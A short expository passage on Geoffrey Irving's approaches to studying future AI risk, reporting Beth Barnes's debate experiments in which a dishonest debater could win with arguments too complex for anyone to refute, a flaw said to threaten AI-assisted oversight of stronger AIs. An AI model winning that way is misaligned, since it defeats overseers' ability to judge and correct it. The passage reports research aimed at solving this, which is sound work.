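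Irving names two other ways to study the future, mathematical theory and small experiments designed around a particular obstacle. These experiments do not always need advanced AI. When Irving worked at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this problem still has no good solution, and that it threatens any method in which AIs help people supervise stronger AIs. He found that debates between the agents of mid-2026 fell apart after a few exchanges, so a rehearsal with those agents could easily have missed the problem.
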